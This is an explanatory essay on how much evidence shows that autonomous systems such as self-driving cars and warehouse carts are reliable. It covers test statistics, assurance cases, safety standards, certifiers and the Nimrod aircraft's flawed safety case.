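| Confidence before testing | Clean uses needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 50% | about 3,270 |
| 80% | about 1,730 |
| 90% | about 830 |

By the rule of three, it takes about 3,000 tests without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses. An engineer who is already 90% confident of this before testing needs far fewer tests, but most of her final confidence comes from her initial judgement. If she can't defend 90% against a colleague who would say 50%, she should run all 3,000.

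### When the record leaves out the kind of failure

The method is conservative only relative to the evidence it includes. Salako and Muhammad show that if a log lists a safety monitor's false alarms and missed dangers only as "failures", the least favourable prior doesn't make up for the missing detail.

For example, a sceptic might think that a good monitor sometimes brakes for nothing but never misses a danger, while a bad monitor sometimes makes both mistakes. If he learns that the monitor missed a danger, he concludes that it is bad, and no later successes will change his mind. If the record lists only "one failure", he has to allow that the monitor may have braked for nothing, so he is less worried than if he knew it had missed a danger.

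In one of Salako and Muhammad's scenarios, a monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then fails once. They calculate how many more correct decisions would restore the assessor's confidence to 95%. If the record omits the type of failure, the assessor needs about ten billion more. If the record includes the type, and the assessor assumes that neither type can be vanishingly rare, the assessor needs about ten trillion more. Without that assumption, no number is enough.

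This last result depends on an extreme sceptic, and Salako and Muhammad chose their figures for illustration, not from a real car. But the thousandfold difference between the other two answers comes from one missing word in a log. When records are incomplete, they propose calculating the result for every possible combination of failure types and using the lowest. For two failures of unknown type, the combinations are two false alarms, two missed dangers, or one of each. If there have been no failures, the missing detail makes no difference.

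### Independent trials, the same machine and the same conditions

All these calculations assume that trials are independent. Suppose the warehouse runs 3,000 brake tests in 30 sessions, each with one dummy on one patch of floor. If the tests within a session always succeed or fail together, the manager effectively has only 30 trials. Her upper bound on the failure rate is then one in ten uses instead of one in 1,000.

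Salako and Muhammad show that if an assessor even slightly doubts that outcomes are independent, the assessor's guaranteed confidence can rise at first but later fall towards zero as clean decisions accumulate. In their model, an outcome can depend on the one before it, as when a car stays on an easy road for hours. An extremely long clean run could therefore come from a good monitor or from a poor one that has worked only in easy conditions. The guarantee holds for longer if engineers vary the conditions.

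For a test record to predict future reliability, the conditions must also stay the same. An overall failure rate combines the failure rates in different situations, weighted by how often each occurs, so miles driven on dry roads are little evidence of how a car will perform in a flood.

The machine must stay the same too, but developers keep changing software. Waymo's 271 million miles combine many releases, because separating them would leave too little data on each. With 20 releases of equal mileage, each would have driven about 13.6 million miles, in which human drivers would have had about 2.9 serious crashes. Even a record of no serious crashes would then be only just enough to show that a release was no worse than human drivers. Waymo therefore doesn't rely on these statistics to approve new software. It says it evaluates each candidate before release and uses the crash data afterwards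 to check that its evaluations work.

An update usually leaves most of the software unchanged, so engineers can carry over some of the old evidence. To do this, they judge how likely the new version is to be at least as safe as the old one. If they are 95% confident that the old brake met its target and 90% confident that the new one is no worse, they can be at least 85% confident that the new one meets it. Further tests then only have to raise their confidence from there to the required level. Salako and Muhammad cite several methods that develop this idea.

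Insurers can instead combine the records of several releases. Jang gives a formula for how much weight a city's own record should get, and similar reasoning applies to a software release. If the release has had *N* crashes, and τ measures how much releases usually differ, the weight is

*Z* = *N*τ² / (*N*τ² + 1)

With a τ of 0.3, meaning that crash rates typically differ by about 30%, a release's own record gets a weight of 0.31 after five crashes and 0.82 after 50. The rest of the estimate comes from the average of all releases. This works well for ordinary updates but not for one that introduces an unusual fault, such as Waymo's August 2025 release, after which its cars began passing stopped school buses.

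A company can also limit the damage by releasing software gradually. After three million miles without a failure, the upper bound is one failure per million miles, so the chance of a failure in the next 10,000 miles is at most about 1%. If those miles go well, the company can release the new version to more cars. Salako and Muhammad call one such method "confidence bootstrapping".

Some AI agents change themselves by learning from experience. Pan and colleagues would treat each lasting change as a repair that needs new tests.

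### Joining the evidence in an assurance case

No single kind of evidence is enough, so engineers often combine several in an assurance case, a structured written argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The warehouse might claim that its carts are acceptably safe on dry floors at up to two metres per second, and support the claim as follows.

| Type of support | Evidence |
|---|---|
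| Tests | The brake worked in 30,000 trials with dummies, so it probably fails at most once in 10,000 uses |
| Analysis | A cart that starts braking three metres from a person stops with a metre to spare |
| Design | A spring clamps the brake shut if the power or the camera fails |
| Monitoring | Staff log every failure, and the manager withdraws the carts if there are two in a month |

The monitoring rule follows from the test result. If a system is used 10,000 times a year and fails at most once in 10,000 uses, as claimed, two failures in one month would happen by chance at most about once in 300 months, so a month with two failures means the claim is probably wrong.

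A reviewer then looks for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a step in the argument. She finds that all the dummies wore reflective vests. The test result may still be true for workers in vests, but it no longer supports the claim for visitors in coats. The warehouse could test the brake with dummies in coats, keep visitors out of the lanes, or make everyone wear a vest. If it runs 3,000 tests with coats and sees no failures, it can claim only that the failure rate for visitors is at most one in 1,000 uses, and someone must decide whether that is acceptable.

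An assurance case can support a stronger claim than tests alone, but it then depends more on its assumptions. Suppose the cart also has a bumper that cuts the power on contact, and 3,000 tests show that the bumper fails at most once in 1,000 uses. If the brake and the bumper fail independently, both fail together at most once in ten million uses. Testing that directly would take 30 million trials. But a power surge might disable both, and Butler and Finelli's objection applies again, because 33,000 tests of the devices separately can't show that they never fail together. The case therefore needs an argument from the design, for example that the bumper works mechanically and shares no parts with the brake.

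### What the standards ask for

Standards give engineers and reviewers a common list of what a safety case should contain. UL 4600 covers the whole safety case for an autonomous product and gives reviewers a structure for examining the evidence behind its claims.

ISO 21448 covers harm that a vehicle causes when nothing in it has broken, for example because a working camera mistakes a shadow for a person. As Betschinske and colleagues summarise it, developers must specify the system, identify hazards, decide how much remaining risk is acceptable, and search for weaknesses and the conditions that trigger them. They must then change the design where necessary, test it in known dangerous situations, and look for unknown ones. After release, they must keep monitoring the system.

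The standard gives the example of emergency brakes that activate for no reason. The developer calculates how far people drive, on average, per rear-end crash. If the average is 500,000 miles, the brake may activate unnecessarily at most once in that distance, and the rule of three requires 1.5 million test miles without it activating unnecessarily. This limit is cautious in one respect, since most unnecessary braking causes no crash. But it also assumes that the brake can prevent every rear-end crash, which it can't.

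By the same calculation, more automated cars would need an impractical amount of test driving. Betschinske and colleagues quote a draft of another standard, ISO/TS 5083, on cars that drive themselves but may ask a human to take over. The draft suggests that about as much road testing as for today's driver-assistance systems "seems appropriate" for these cars. That much testing is feasible, but this doesn't show that it is enough.

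ISO/PAS 8800 extends ISO 21448 and ISO 26262, an older standard on electrical and electronic faults, to AI components. It gives guidance on how to build a convincing argument that such a component is safe. A company can follow all these standards and still build an unsafe car, because the standards mostly describe what developers must examine and justify, not how a car must perform.

### Relying on a certifier

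A passenger can't check 30,000 brake tests or a model of road hazards, but she can rely on someone who can, as Schmidt and Blatt expect most users of AI to do. A certifier examines the evidence and declares that a system meets a standard. The passenger then needs to know only whether the certifier is competent, has no stake in the result, and sometimes refuses to certify a system. These questions are not easy, but journalists, courts and insurers can help answer them.

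Anyone relying on a certificate also needs to know what it covers. Waymo reports that an independent audit found its remote-assistance programme in line with the industry's best practices. Yet a remote assistant gave the wrong answer about a school bus in Austin. The audit may have been accurate about the programme's practices, but it did not guarantee that every answer would be right. A certificate should therefore name the software version, the operating conditions it covers and the changes that would invalidate it.

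Liu and colleagues argue that driverless cars still lack a systematic programme of independent tests, and cite a survey in which only 13% of American drivers said they would trust riding in one. They propose a test of basic skills, like a driving test, followed by the simulation with added dangerous events. The testers would not need access to the car's software. This protects the company's secrets and lets testers treat every car alike, but the certifier can't use evidence about how the car works.

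### Persuasive but unsound

An assurance case can convince its readers and still be wrong. A British Nimrod surveillance aircraft had a safety case when it caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because the type had flown for about 30 years, and had treated the work largely as paperwork. Nancy Leveson has argued more generally that people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is.

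Defenders reply that a written argument at least lets others look for its mistakes. Without one, the Nimrod's engineers could have held the same assumption and left no document for anyone to criticise. Salako and Muhammad mention a newer approach, Assurance 2.0, which responds to this weakness by requiring authors to record defeaters and keep updating the case as evidence arrives. The warehouse could go further and pay an outside reviewer for each serious defeater she finds.

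This reply is reasonable, but it depends on reviewers finding the flaws. Anthropic tested its automated auditor by planting faults, and researchers could test reviewers the same way. They could add known errors, such as tests in which every dummy wears a vest, to a set of assurance cases and count how many the reviewers catch. A certifier who missed half of them would give passengers much less reason for confidence than one who missed one in 20.
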